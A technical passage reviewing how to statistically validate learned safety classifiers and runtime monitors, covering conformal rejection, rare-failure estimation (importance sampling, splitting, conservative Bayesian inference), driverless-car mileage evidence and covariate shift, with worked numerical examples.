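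The number of misses a falsifier finds does not measure the error rate either. The neuron and quadcopter networks that went into the loop had missed 12 and 4 of 10,000 random states in their original tests, yet the first searches found hundreds of misses or more. For the powertrain, the searches found about as many misses at the end as at the beginning, although the miss rate on random states had more than halved. Combining misses found by search with those from a random sample gives a meaningless rate. If a tester added the 70 misses from one search to a random sample of 10,000 states containing 15 misses, the apparent rate would jump from 0.15% to 0.84%. A tester can validly count deliberately chosen failures only by knowing the probability of drawing each one and weighting it accordingly.

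A retrained network also needs its own random test, because further training changes how it classifies states far from the added examples, in ways that the training procedure alone does not reveal. In *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches*, Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2021) trained a Bayesian network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values, on a model of three connected water tanks. It made 250 errors on 10,000 test states. After they retrained it with additional random states, it made 814, probably because they had tuned the training settings for the original data. With new settings, the errors fell to 141.

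An old test set can be reused if it played no part in the retraining. For the three NSC models on which the loop ended by itself, the falsifier supplied the training examples and determined when the loop stopped, so the random test states remained independent. With zero misses among 10,000 of those states, the 95% upper limit on the joint miss probability is 0.03%. The sequential certificates that Phan and colleagues published apply to the networks as first trained. If the same tests were run on the retrained powertrain network and its true joint miss probability were 0.15%, it would probably pass the test for misses but almost certainly fail the one for accuracy, since its measured accuracy had dropped to about 97%.

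### Rejecting uncertain predictions

Some misses will remain after any amount of retraining, and a bound on their frequency cannot be used to detect individual misses. Neural predictive monitoring (NPM), the successor to NSC, checks each prediction while the machine is running and rejects those that look unreliable. The machine can then switch to a fail-safe mode or run a slower, more accurate procedure. Labelling a state with dReal, one such procedure, takes about 0.9 seconds for the cruise-control model and 2.4 seconds for the water tanks, which is too long for many emergencies.

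The check uses conformal prediction. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues published the first version in 2019 in *Conformal Predictions for Hybrid System State Classification*. They trained each network on 14,000 states and kept 6,000 for calibration. They define the strangeness of a label for a given state as 1 minus the probability the network assigns to it. For a new state, they compute the strangeness of both labels and compare each with the strangeness of the calibration states' true labels. The p-value of a label is the share of calibration states whose true labels are at least as strange.

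Suppose a new state scores 0.97. The label "positive" then has a strangeness of 0.03, and "negative" has 0.97. If 300 of the 6,000 calibration states are stranger than 0.03 and 6 are stranger than 0.97, the two p-values are about 5% and 0.1%. The prediction's credibility is the larger p-value, 5%, and its confidence is one minus the smaller, or 99.9%. Low confidence means the other label is also plausible, and low credibility means even the predicted label fits poorly. The conformal guarantee is an average over many new states, as it is for alarm thresholds, so it does not support Bortolussi and colleagues' informal description of confidence as the probability that the prediction is correct.

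Bortolussi and colleagues tested the rule on 10,000 states each from the neuron, pendulum and cruise-control models. The networks made 44 errors, counting misses and false alarms, and the rule rejected 43 of them, along with about 570 correct predictions. It rejected 4.8% of the neuron states and less than 1% of the states from each of the other two models. These results are somewhat optimistic because they chose the cut-offs by eye from plots of the same test states, although without using the true labels. For the neuron, they accepted a prediction only if the other label was stranger than practically all 6,000 calibration states, so a single odd calibration state could shift the cut-off considerably.

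Both p-values depend only on the network's score, and confidence and credibility never decrease as the score moves from 0.5 towards 0 or 1. Apart from random tie-breaking, rejecting predictions with low confidence or low credibility is therefore the same as rejecting every state whose score falls in a band around 0.5. If a rejection triggers the same fail-safe mode as an alarm, the procedure is equivalent to lowering the alarm threshold to the bottom of the band. It therefore does not catch a miss with an extremely low score.

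This also casts doubt on Bortolussi and colleagues' claim that the conformal measures separate errors from correct predictions better than the plain difference between the two class probabilities. That difference ranks the states in the same order, so with a suitable cut-off it would reject the same ones. The calibration states help in choosing the cut-off but don't improve the ranking.

### Retraining on uncertain states

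*Neural Predictive Monitoring* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, also 2019), the full version of the method, chooses the cut-offs automatically. It computes the confidence and credibility of each calibration state, leaving that state out of the comparison, and records whether the network was wrong about it. A support vector classifier then finds the cut-offs that best separate errors from correct predictions. Because errors are rare, missing one carries a higher penalty than rejecting a correct prediction, and developers can raise that penalty further. Checking a prediction takes at most 2 milliseconds.

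The rejection rule also selects new training examples, an approach known as active learning. For most models, one round goes as follows:

1. Draw 100,000 random states, label those that the rule rejects, and add them temporarily to the calibration set to obtain a sharper rule.
2. Draw another 200,000 random states and label those that the sharper rule rejects.
3. Divide these states between the training set and the calibration set in the original proportion of 70 to 30, retrain the network and compute new cut-offs.

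Only rejected states need labels, whereas a genetic algorithm needs a label for every candidate it examines. Each round took about 10 minutes for the simplest models and 2.25 hours for the two that needed dReal.

The evaluation covered the neuron, helicopter, cruise-control and water-tank models and an artificial pancreas, where the unsafe outcome is low blood sugar. As a control, Bortolussi and colleagues retrained the same networks with an equal number of random states. The table sums their results over the five models, each tested on 10,000 states. The counts include fractions because they are averages over five training runs.

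| Per 50,000 test states | Before retraining | Retrained on random states | Retrained on uncertain states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 87.6 | 73.2 | 24.4 |
| Misses that the rule did not reject | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| False alarms | 120.8 | 87.6 | 25.0 |
| Share of states rejected, average | 6.2% | 5.3% | 1.2% |

Training on uncertain states reduced misses by 72%, compared with 16% for random states. It also reduced false alarms, which NSC's loop did not. NSC retrains only on missed positives, which expands the region where the classifier raises an alarm. NPM adds both positive and negative uncertain states, so the network learns the boundary of that region more precisely.

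If a machine falls back to a safe mode after every rejection, only the misses that the rule accepts matter. After retraining, these rose from an average of 0.2 per run to 1.4, or from one to seven over all five runs. These counts are too small to show that retraining made the system less safe, especially as the runs probably shared their test states, but they show no improvement either. The clear benefit is that the machine has to enter safe mode in only 1.2% of states instead of 6.2%. Reporting only the drop from 87.6 misses to 24.4 would suggest a safety gain that the complete system did not have.

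Retraining also weakens the conformal guarantee, which depends on the calibration states resembling the new states that the machine will encounter, whatever the distribution of the training set. Bortolussi and colleagues require the enlarged training and calibration sets to have the same distribution, so they divide the new states between the two sets at random. After active learning, the calibration set therefore contains too many difficult states. This probably makes the p-values too large and the rule too cautious, but the stated error level no longer follows from the theory. A developer can avoid the problem by calibrating on a fresh random sample after the last round.

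The 2021 study extended the comparison to six models. Averaged over the models, the conformal version detected 99.5% of errors while rejecting about 5% of states. It detected every error in five models and 97.2% of those in the helicopter model. Of the two versions based on Bayesian networks, one detected 86.2% of errors, and the other detected 95.3% but rejected almost 10% of states. After one round of active learning, the conformal version's average error rate fell from 0.32% to 0.18%. On the helicopter, retraining again reduced rejections but not undetected errors, which stayed at about three. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that retraining can introduce new errors and expect the rejection rule to detect them.

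### Later versions

NPM originally gave a yes-or-no prediction for a fully known state. For systems that behave randomly, Cairoli and colleagues describe a version that predicts a safety margin, which is how much disturbance a trajectory could tolerate before violating the requirement. They simulate many trajectories from each training state and train a network to predict a low and a high quantile of the margin. Calibration then widens or narrows this range until it covers the required share of outcomes. If the range includes negative margins, the system may violate the requirement. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* extends this work to systems whose possible futures fall into distinct groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

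The monitor in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* works from past measurements and comes in two versions. One classifies the measurements directly, and the other first reconstructs the underlying states and then classifies those. Both reject uncertain predictions and retrain on them. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026), on image-based monitors, cites this method as a predecessor. Measurement-based and image-based monitors both receive their inputs as a continuous stream, and Cairoli and colleagues warn that successive observations from one run are not exchangeable. The conformal guarantee therefore does not apply to them without modification, even if each observation looks like those in the calibration set.

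## Estimating error rates too small to observe directly

Safety requirements for whole machines often concern failures too rare to observe in any practical test. To show with 95% confidence that a machine's rate of dangerous failures is below one per 10⁹ hours, testers need about 3 × 10⁹ hours of operation without such a failure, by the same formula as for a test set without misses. This would take 342,000 years with one machine or 342 years with a thousand.

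Some industries set requirements at this level. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote limits of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil airliners and 10⁻¹² failures per hour for a safety processor on urban trains. The airliner limit is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just meets it has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that requirements like these prompted the 1993 paper.

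### What direct testing can show

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure takes 114 years on average. A test with a 5% risk of rejecting a good computer and a 1% risk of accepting one ten times worse must run until the third failure, which takes 342 years.

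They also examined two shortcuts. The first is to extrapolate from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove its bugs. In an experiment from the early 1980s, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

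The other shortcut is redundancy. If three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and they fail independently, two fail together about 3 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. But a year of testing without a joint failure shows only that the joint rate is below roughly 10⁻⁴ per hour, so independence remains an assumption. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. Separately trained classifiers can also fail together, for example when they learned from the same incomplete labels.

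Butler and Finelli found one exception. A system that receives one input a day, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second per input, needs only about 1.3 years of testing. Learned classifiers partly fit this description, since a network that takes a millisecond per state can classify 3 × 10⁹ states in 35 days. But computing the true labels for that many states with dReal, at 0.9 seconds each, would take one processor 86 years. Tests on camera images would also require finding or making the images.

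Littlewood and Strigini put the problem in terms of what an observer should believe. If the observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 1% chance of surviving another 99,000. An observer must see 10⁹ hours without failure before expecting an even chance of another 10⁹. Strong prior beliefs can shorten the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. In one published example, an observer who will test for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours must already believe roughly that before testing.

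### Driverless miles

Road deaths are more frequent than aircraft catastrophes but still rare per mile. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety compared with US drivers in 2013. All figures below are at 95% confidence.

| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
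|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the test has no such event | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Own rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than human drivers, if truly 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 500 years to complete that test for deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving before release.

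Ten years later, the miles are accumulating after release. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) put the company's total in August at more than 200 million miles. A month later, Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reported 271 million. The fleet adds 50 million miles every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

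Waymo's cars have driven far enough to estimate their injury crash rate directly. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. These two numbers imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with 1,026 for human drivers. With that many crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between 79% and 84%.

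The choice of human drivers for comparison matters much more. Waymo's benchmark is about 380 injury crashes per 100 million miles, nearly five times the 77 reported injuries in Kalra and Paddock's national figures. A higher benchmark is reasonable because the definitions differ and city streets have more crashes per mile than motorways. Still, compared with the national figure, Waymo's own rate of about 68 per 100 million miles would look only slightly better than human driving. An independent comparison of crashes in general supports a large but smaller improvement. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The largest figure in circulation, in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), also comes from Waymo.

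A low death rate is harder to demonstrate. Average US drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over 271 million miles. A record with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles required in the table, and a single death would raise the requirement to 435 million. At 50 million miles a quarter, reaching 11 billion miles would take about another 55 years.

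That last figure, however, assumes an improvement of only 20%. If the true death rate were 80% below the human average, a test of 580 million miles that allows up to two deaths would have an 87% chance of showing that the cars are safer than average. Waymo would drive that distance in about 18 months. The RAND figures therefore look too pessimistic for a fleet much safer than human drivers, but about right for one only slightly safer.

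A total of miles driven also covers many versions of the software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by an unlimited amount, and that only another long run without failure can show that it hasn't. Even if testers ignore the updates, 271 million miles at 25 miles per hour is about 11 million hours. If a given kind of failure never occurred in that time, the 95% upper limit on its rate would be 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, still 280 times the aviation requirement.

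### Importance sampling

If dangerous inputs are rare, testers can sample them more often than they occur in use and correct for it afterwards. This is importance sampling. If f(x) is the real probability of input x and q(x) is its probability in the test, each miss counts with the weight f(x)/q(x), and the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ miss(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where miss(xᵢ) is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.

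Suppose a train's camera encounters people on the track in three conditions, and the testers collect 1,000 images of each.

| Condition | Share in use | Share in test | Weight | Misses | Misses × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 98.99% | 33.3% | 2.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear night | 1% | 33.3% | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Fog at night | 0.01% | 33.3% | 0.0003 | 200 | 0.06 |

The weighted misses add up to 0.09, which divided by 3,000 images gives an estimated miss rate of 0.003%. The raw miss rate in the test is 6.7%, more than two thousand times as high. A random sample of 3,000 images of people on the track would probably contain no foggy images and no misses, so it would not show that the camera misses one person in five in fog.

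Although the estimate is 0.003%, the testers can certify an upper limit of only about 0.3%. A thousand daylight images without a miss are compatible with a daylight miss rate that high, and daylight makes up almost all real use. A random sample of 3,000 images with no misses would give a limit of 0.1%. A single daylight miss would also raise the estimate from 0.003% to 0.1%. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) makes this objection to importance sampling in general, arguing that a few samples with large weights can distort the whole estimate.

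The method needs far fewer runs than random simulation when testers know where the failures are. Suppose a simulated distance sensor has normally distributed errors, and the machine fails to brake if the sensor overestimates the distance by more than five standard deviations. The probability of this is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and random simulation needs about 350 million runs to estimate it with a standard error of 10%. If the testers instead shift the error distribution so that it is centred on +5 standard deviations, about half of the runs fail. An error of 5 then gets a weight of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ and an error of 6 gets 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, because errors that large are much rarer under the original distribution than under the shifted one. About 570 runs give the same precision.

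Suppose the machine has another flaw that the testers don't know about. If the sensor underestimates the distance by more than 4.5 standard deviations, the software discards the reading as a false echo and again fails to brake. This happens with a probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, twelve times that of the known failure. The shifted distribution almost never produces such errors, since they lie at least 9.5 standard deviations from its centre. The testers will therefore still report 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ with a standard error of 10%, and they will see no sign in their data that the true probability is 13 times as high.

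A common precaution is to draw half of the runs from the real distribution. No weight can then exceed 2, so no single failure can distort the estimate much. But those 285 runs have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the second flaw. Ruling out an unknown failure still takes as many real-distribution samples as before.

Road tests vary in many more dimensions than a single sensor error. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, identify the choice of sampling distribution as the main challenge in using importance sampling for these tests, because a route's road geometry, weather and traffic can affect the system in combination. They found no published work that applies importance sampling to real test drives, although researchers often use it in simulation.

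### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare steps. Testers choose a measure of how close a run came to failure, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. They simulate 1,000 runs, keep the 100 that came closest, and set the first level at the distance all 100 reached. They copy each of these runs ten times, restart the copies from the moment the original run reached that level, and let new random events determine what happens next. They repeat this process, keeping the closest tenth each time, until the runs reach a collision.

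The estimated collision probability is the product of the shares of runs kept at each level. If each of six levels keeps a tenth of the runs, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The procedure takes about 6,000 runs, and in the ideal case its standard error is about 23% of the estimate. Random simulation would need 18 million runs for the same precision. In practice, copies of the same run resemble one another, so the error is larger.

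Unlike importance sampling, the procedure doesn't require testers to know in advance where the failures are, but it does require a measure that increases as a run approaches any important failure. If a classifier suddenly stops detecting a pedestrian at a distance, the runs leading to that failure look safe until it happens, and the procedure may discard them at the first level. The falsifiers used for retraining have the same trouble finding isolated pockets of missed detections.

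### Aiming for an upper bound

For certification, an estimate that is too high is much less harmful than one that is too low. Deep probabilistic accelerated evaluation, a method that Mansur Arief and others published in 2021, is therefore designed to overestimate. It trains a neural network on simulated runs to separate failures from safe outcomes, then moves the network's boundary outwards to enclose a region meant to contain every failure. Importance sampling is used to estimate the probability of that region. If the region contains every failure, its probability is an upper limit on the failure probability, apart from sampling error.

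Suppose the testers know that the machine brakes correctly when the distance sensor's error is −4.2 or +4.8 standard deviations, and that a larger error in either direction never makes the machine safer. Every failure must then lie outside that range. The probability of an error outside it is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, so the failure rate is at most this value, which is about four times the true rate of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. The bound includes failures from the false-echo flaw, even though the testers never observed it.

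The guarantee depends on the assumption that larger errors are never safer. This is plausible for a sensor error or a shorter braking distance. Camera images usually can't be ordered from safer to less safe in this way, and a network can misjudge an ordinary scene while handling harder ones correctly.

### Extrapolating from a fitted curve

The methods above need at least some simulated failures. Levy and Katz's method, RoMA, estimates an error probability without observing any. It takes one correctly classified image, makes a few hundred copies with small random disturbances, and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong label on each copy. If these values follow a normal distribution, its mean and standard deviation determine how often the confidence in a wrong label exceeds a chosen limit.

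In one example with a limit of 60%, the values average 49.9% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The limit is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so about 4% of disturbed images exceed it. Levy and Katz first check the fit with a standard test of normality. On CIFAR10, only 1,282 of 10,000 images passed. For the others they apply the Box-Cox transformation, which raises the values to a power chosen to make their distribution look more normal, and then check again. For one transformed image the limit is 3.71 standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to an error probability of 0.01%. (They print a robustness score equivalent to 0.02%.)

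A few hundred values can show that the middle of a distribution looks normal, but they include almost nothing from the far tail, where the errors are. The probability of exceeding the mean by more than six standard deviations is about one in a billion for a normal distribution, but about one in 38,000 for a Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom and the same variance. A few hundred values are often too few to distinguish the two. Confidence scores also cannot exceed 100%, so they are never exactly normal. RoMA seems reasonable for comparing networks or for estimating probabilities around 1%, but at 10⁻⁹ its result would depend almost entirely on the assumed distribution. RoMA also considers only disturbances of known images, so it does not measure how often the network misses new ones.

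Extreme value analysis has a better mathematical basis because it fits only the most extreme observations, using distributions derived for that purpose. In driving, it uses the closest near misses to estimate how often a collision would occur. Betschinske and colleagues describe work by Åsljung and others that obtained collision rates consistent with traffic statistics from much less driving than a direct test would require. The estimates depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness to a collision. There may also be few near misses before a crash if a driver never looks up or a classifier fails without warning.

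### Conservative Bayesian inference

Developers usually have evidence from design reviews, earlier products and simulations, which a Bayesian analysis can combine with test results. The analysis normally requires a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test, and nobody has evidence that detailed. The choice of prior affects the required test length, even between common priors meant to express ignorance. With a flat prior, showing with 95% probability that the rate is at most p takes the usual 3.0/p hours of testing without failures. With Jeffreys' prior, it takes 1.9/p hours, which is 36% less testing with no additional evidence.

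Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood and Strigini's group at City, University of London helped to develop, asks for much less. The developer states only one belief, for example a probability θ that the failure rate is at most some low value ε. Many prior distributions agree with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. To support a rate of at most p, where p is larger than ε, the least favourable prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the rate is at most p is therefore at least

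θe^(−εt) / [θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−pt)].

Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a driverless car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human average. The formula then requires 76 million miles without a death before the developer can be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than the human average. The standard test, which uses no prior evidence, requires 275 million. For 99%, the two requirements rise to 244 million and 422 million miles. If the developer is only 50% sure at the start, reaching 95% takes 300 million miles, more than the standard test, because the method assumes the worst case for the other 50%.

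For the aviation requirement of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the same 90% belief in a rate ten times lower reduces the test from 3 billion hours to 830 million, which is still infeasible. The initial 90% belief also needs evidence. By another of Littlewood and Strigini's formulas, a developer who starts with no opinion of a design method and sees it succeed all n times should give the next product a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight earlier products, all shown to have met the target.

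Conservative inference supports stronger claims if the developer can argue that the system may have no dangerous faults at all. If the developer is 90% confident of this and the system has run for some period without failure, the probability that it fails in the next period of equal length is at most 2.6%, whatever the failure rate would be if there were faults. An observer who started with no knowledge of the failure rate would put that probability at 50%. Such an argument can work for a small, formally verified program, but it is hard to imagine for a classifier of camera images, which almost certainly misses something.

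Strigini (2025), in *A brief update on inevitable doubt*, observes that writing out a probabilistic argument in full can show that a claim is outlandish, though a similar claim may still be provable. Usually the developer has to make the claim more modest and find evidence that the argument turned out to require.

### Ways to shorten road tests

Betschinske and colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Darmstadt, reviewed ten ways to reduce the driving needed to validate driver assistance and automated driving. They found that all ten had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace road testing. Continental, which supplies such systems, funded the work and employs two of the researchers, so one might have expected a conclusion more favorable to these methods. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings behind their conclusion are subjective.

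The easiest way to shorten a test is to require less confidence in its result. The example in ISO 21448, the international standard they start from, uses 67% confidence, and raising this to 99% would roughly quadruple the test distance. They found no publication that defends lowering the confidence level as a method. The table lists some of the other approaches.

| Approach | How it saves driving | Main difficulty |
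|---|---|---|
| Counting precursors | measures a frequent trigger and how often it leads to failure, then multiplies | the second probability can change with each new system |
| Redundant channels | tests each channel against a weaker requirement | channels can fail together |
| Demanding routes | drives where failures are more likely | no published way to correct the resulting rate |
| Replaying recordings | runs new software on old sensor data | different sensors would have recorded different data |
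| Scenario testing | tests selected situations and weights them by frequency | no accepted measure of when the selection is complete |

Estimating a rare failure by counting its precursors may not reduce the driving a test requires. Suppose an automatic brake may intervene wrongly at most once in a million kilometres, and its software wrongly predicts a collision once every thousand kilometres. Then at most one in a thousand wrong predictions may lead to braking. Testing the intervention rate directly at 95% confidence takes 3.0 million kilometres without a wrong intervention. The alternative is to estimate first how often wrong predictions occur and then what fraction of them lead to braking. If the tester splits the 5% risk of error evenly between these steps, the second needs about 3,700 wrong predictions without braking, which take 3.7 million kilometres to collect on the road. This method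 saves driving only if the predictions come from another source, such as recordings from an older vehicle, and the tester then has to show that the new vehicle would produce the same kind of predictions.

Simulation could reduce physical testing the most, since a computer can simulate any number of hours. But Betschinske and colleagues judge that models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles are not yet accurate enough for fully virtual testing, and that even small discrepancies can change the outcome considerably. They also cite evidence that systems do not always behave similarly in similar situations. Scenario testing usually relies on that assumption, for example when tests at two speeds are taken to cover the speeds in between.

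Developers can check a simulator against reality only for events that happen often enough to measure. With 271 million miles of driving, Waymo could test a simulator's predictions of injury crashes quite precisely. Checking a prediction of one failure in 10⁹ hours would take the billions of hours on the road that the simulator was supposed to replace. Betschinske and colleagues expect scenario testing to shape future validation, but they think developers will still depend partly on road tests, because they need real driving data to find the scenarios they have left out.

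## When the inputs in use differ from the inputs tested

A certified error rate holds only for the input distribution that the testers sampled. If the inputs in use come from a different distribution, the certificate puts no limit on the classifier's error rate.

Phan and colleagues measured how much this can matter. Most of their test states came from uniform or balanced sampling, whereas a real machine visits some states often and others hardly ever. They simulated each model from random starting states, recorded the states it passed through, and drew 10,000 test states in proportion to how often they were visited. For this test they trained new networks on 10,000 visited states and 10,000 uniformly sampled ones. The table compares these with the earlier networks, which were trained and tested only on uniformly sampled states.

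| Model | Accuracy, uniform states | Accuracy, visited states | Errors per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 99.81% | 99.91% | 19 → 9 |
| Pendulum | 99.98% | 99.93% | 2 → 7 |
| Quadcopter | 99.83% | 99.84% | 17 → 16 |
| Cruise control | 99.95% | 99.14% | 5 → 86 |
| Helicopter | 98.49% | 98.77% | 151 → 123 |
| Powertrain | 96.68% | 100% | 332 → 0 |

Accuracy on the powertrain rose by 3.32 points to 100%, so Phan and colleagues conclude that its visited states are easy to classify. Accuracy on cruise control fell by only 0.81 points, but this meant 17 times as many errors, even though half of the training data came from visited states. A network trained only on uniformly sampled states would probably have done worse.

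They report no miss rates for this test. They note that visit-weighted samples are typically very unbalanced, so the powertrain's 100% may only mean that almost none of its visited states were positive. For cruise control, the observed joint miss probability could be anything from zero to 0.86%, and the upper end of that range is more than four times the 0.2% limit in their sequential tests.

### Four kinds of change

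The mix of inputs can change while the correct label for each input stays the same, as when a robot tested in summer has to work in winter darkness. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

The relation between input and label can also change. When a train's brakes wear, a speed and distance that used to be safe become dangerous, even though the measurements are the same. Reweighting old examples does not help, because their labels are now wrong. If engineers can measure what has changed, they can add it as an input. Phan and colleagues did this with the neuron model, letting up to five of its constants vary by 50% in either direction and training on 110,000 states. The joint miss probability was 0.2% with one or two varying constants and 1.3% to 1.6% with three to five, probably because the same number of training states had to cover a much larger space.

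New kinds of object are harder to deal with. If testers staged only people on the track, they have no evidence about fallen trees.

Feedback occurs when a classifier's alarms change its later inputs. After an alarm slows a robot, the robot's camera films the scene from different distances and at different speeds than in recordings made without alarms. Slowing the robot can also make it impossible to tell whether the alarm was correct, since nobody knows whether the robot would otherwise have hit anything.

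### How a 1% miss rate becomes 5%

Suppose a delivery robot's detector misses 0.5% of people in daylight and 10.5% in the dark. Testers collect their positive examples in summer, when 5% of encounters with people happen in the dark. The share rises to 45% in December.

| Light | Miss rate | Share in test | Contribution | Share in December | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.5% | 95% | 0.475% | 55% | 0.275% |
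| Dark | 10.5% | 5% | 0.525% | 45% | 4.725% |
| All | | | **1.0%** | | **5.0%** |

The detector still gives every image the same score. A larger summer test would only have estimated the 1% miss rate more precisely. Reporting the miss rates for daylight and darkness separately would have been more useful, because as long as both rates hold, no mix of the two conditions can raise the overall miss rate above 10.5%.

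### Reweighting the calibration examples

If the developer knows how the mix of inputs has changed, the old calibration examples can still set a valid threshold. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration example x by the density ratio w(x), which is the example's frequency in use divided by its frequency in the calibration data, as in importance sampling.

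In the robot example, a daylight image gets a weight of 55/95, or about 0.58, and an image taken in the dark gets 45/5, or 9. For a new image x and a target miss rate α, the threshold is the highest calibration score t for which

[w(x) + total weight of calibration positives scoring below t] / [w(x) + total weight of all calibration positives] ≤ α.

With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal rule. Any constant factor in the weights cancels, so the developer needs only relative frequencies. The guarantee is still an average over calibration sets.

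The method relies heavily on the few examples that resemble the new conditions. Of 1,000 summer positives, 50 were taken in the dark, and these now have 45% of the total weight. The effective sample size is about 229 by a common rule of thumb, (Σw)²/Σw². With only 500 positives and a 1% target, a single new image taken in the dark has 1.8% of the total weight, which already exceeds the target. No threshold then meets the condition, and the robot has to raise an alarm on every image taken in the dark.

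Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Over 5,000 random splits, the intervals contained it 90.2% of the time when the test data resembled the calibration data. When the test data were resampled to favour certain measurements, this fell to 82.2%, raising the error rate from 9.8% to 17.8%. Using the correct weights brought coverage back up to 90.8%, though it varied more between splits.

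The guarantee requires that the correct label for each input has not changed, that the calibration data include every kind of input met in use, and that the developer knows the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues knew the weights because they had created the shift. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the guarantee is exact only when the weights are known. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) bounds the error for the particular calibration set drawn, rather than the average over calibration sets, but also assumes known weights.

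Developers usually have to estimate the weights, for example by training a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that this can fail without warning. The study tested four classifiers that screen text prompts for harmful content, so its figures may not carry over to physical systems. For three of the four, the second classifier separated old from new inputs perfectly. It therefore gave every old example a weight near zero, and the program raised these weights to its allowed minimum. This left all the old examples weighted equally, as they were before reweighting. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which looks ideal but here resulted from the failed reweighting.

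Compressing the data from thousands of dimensions to 32 before estimating the weights helped in both tests Leong reports on a real shift. The share of prediction sets that contained the correct label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for one classifier and from 69.0% to 89.5% for the other, against a target of 90%. But the theory does not cover these results, because the calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so more than the mix of inputs had changed.

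### Preparing for an unknown mix

A developer who does not know the future mix of inputs can instead assume a limit on how far it will move. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes one such method, by Cauchois and others. The developer picks a measure of distance between distributions and a maximum distance ρ, then calibrates to a stricter target so that the error rate meets the original target for every distribution within ρ of the tested one.

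Two simple bounds limit how much the miss rate can rise when the inputs change. If no kind of positive becomes more than Γ times as frequent, the miss rate can rise by at most a factor of Γ. If no event's probability changes by more than ρ, the miss rate can rise by at most ρ. In the robot example, darkness becomes nine times as frequent, so the first bound gives a miss rate of at most 9%, compared with the true 5%. The second gives 41%, because the share of dark cases rises by 40 percentage points.

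To keep the miss rate at 1% after any shift with Γ = 9, the developer has to calibrate to 0.11%. For an average guarantee, that takes at least 899 positives instead of 99, and it causes more false alarms. The developer can't determine the right value of Γ or ρ from the calibration data, and has to choose it from knowledge of where the machine will work.

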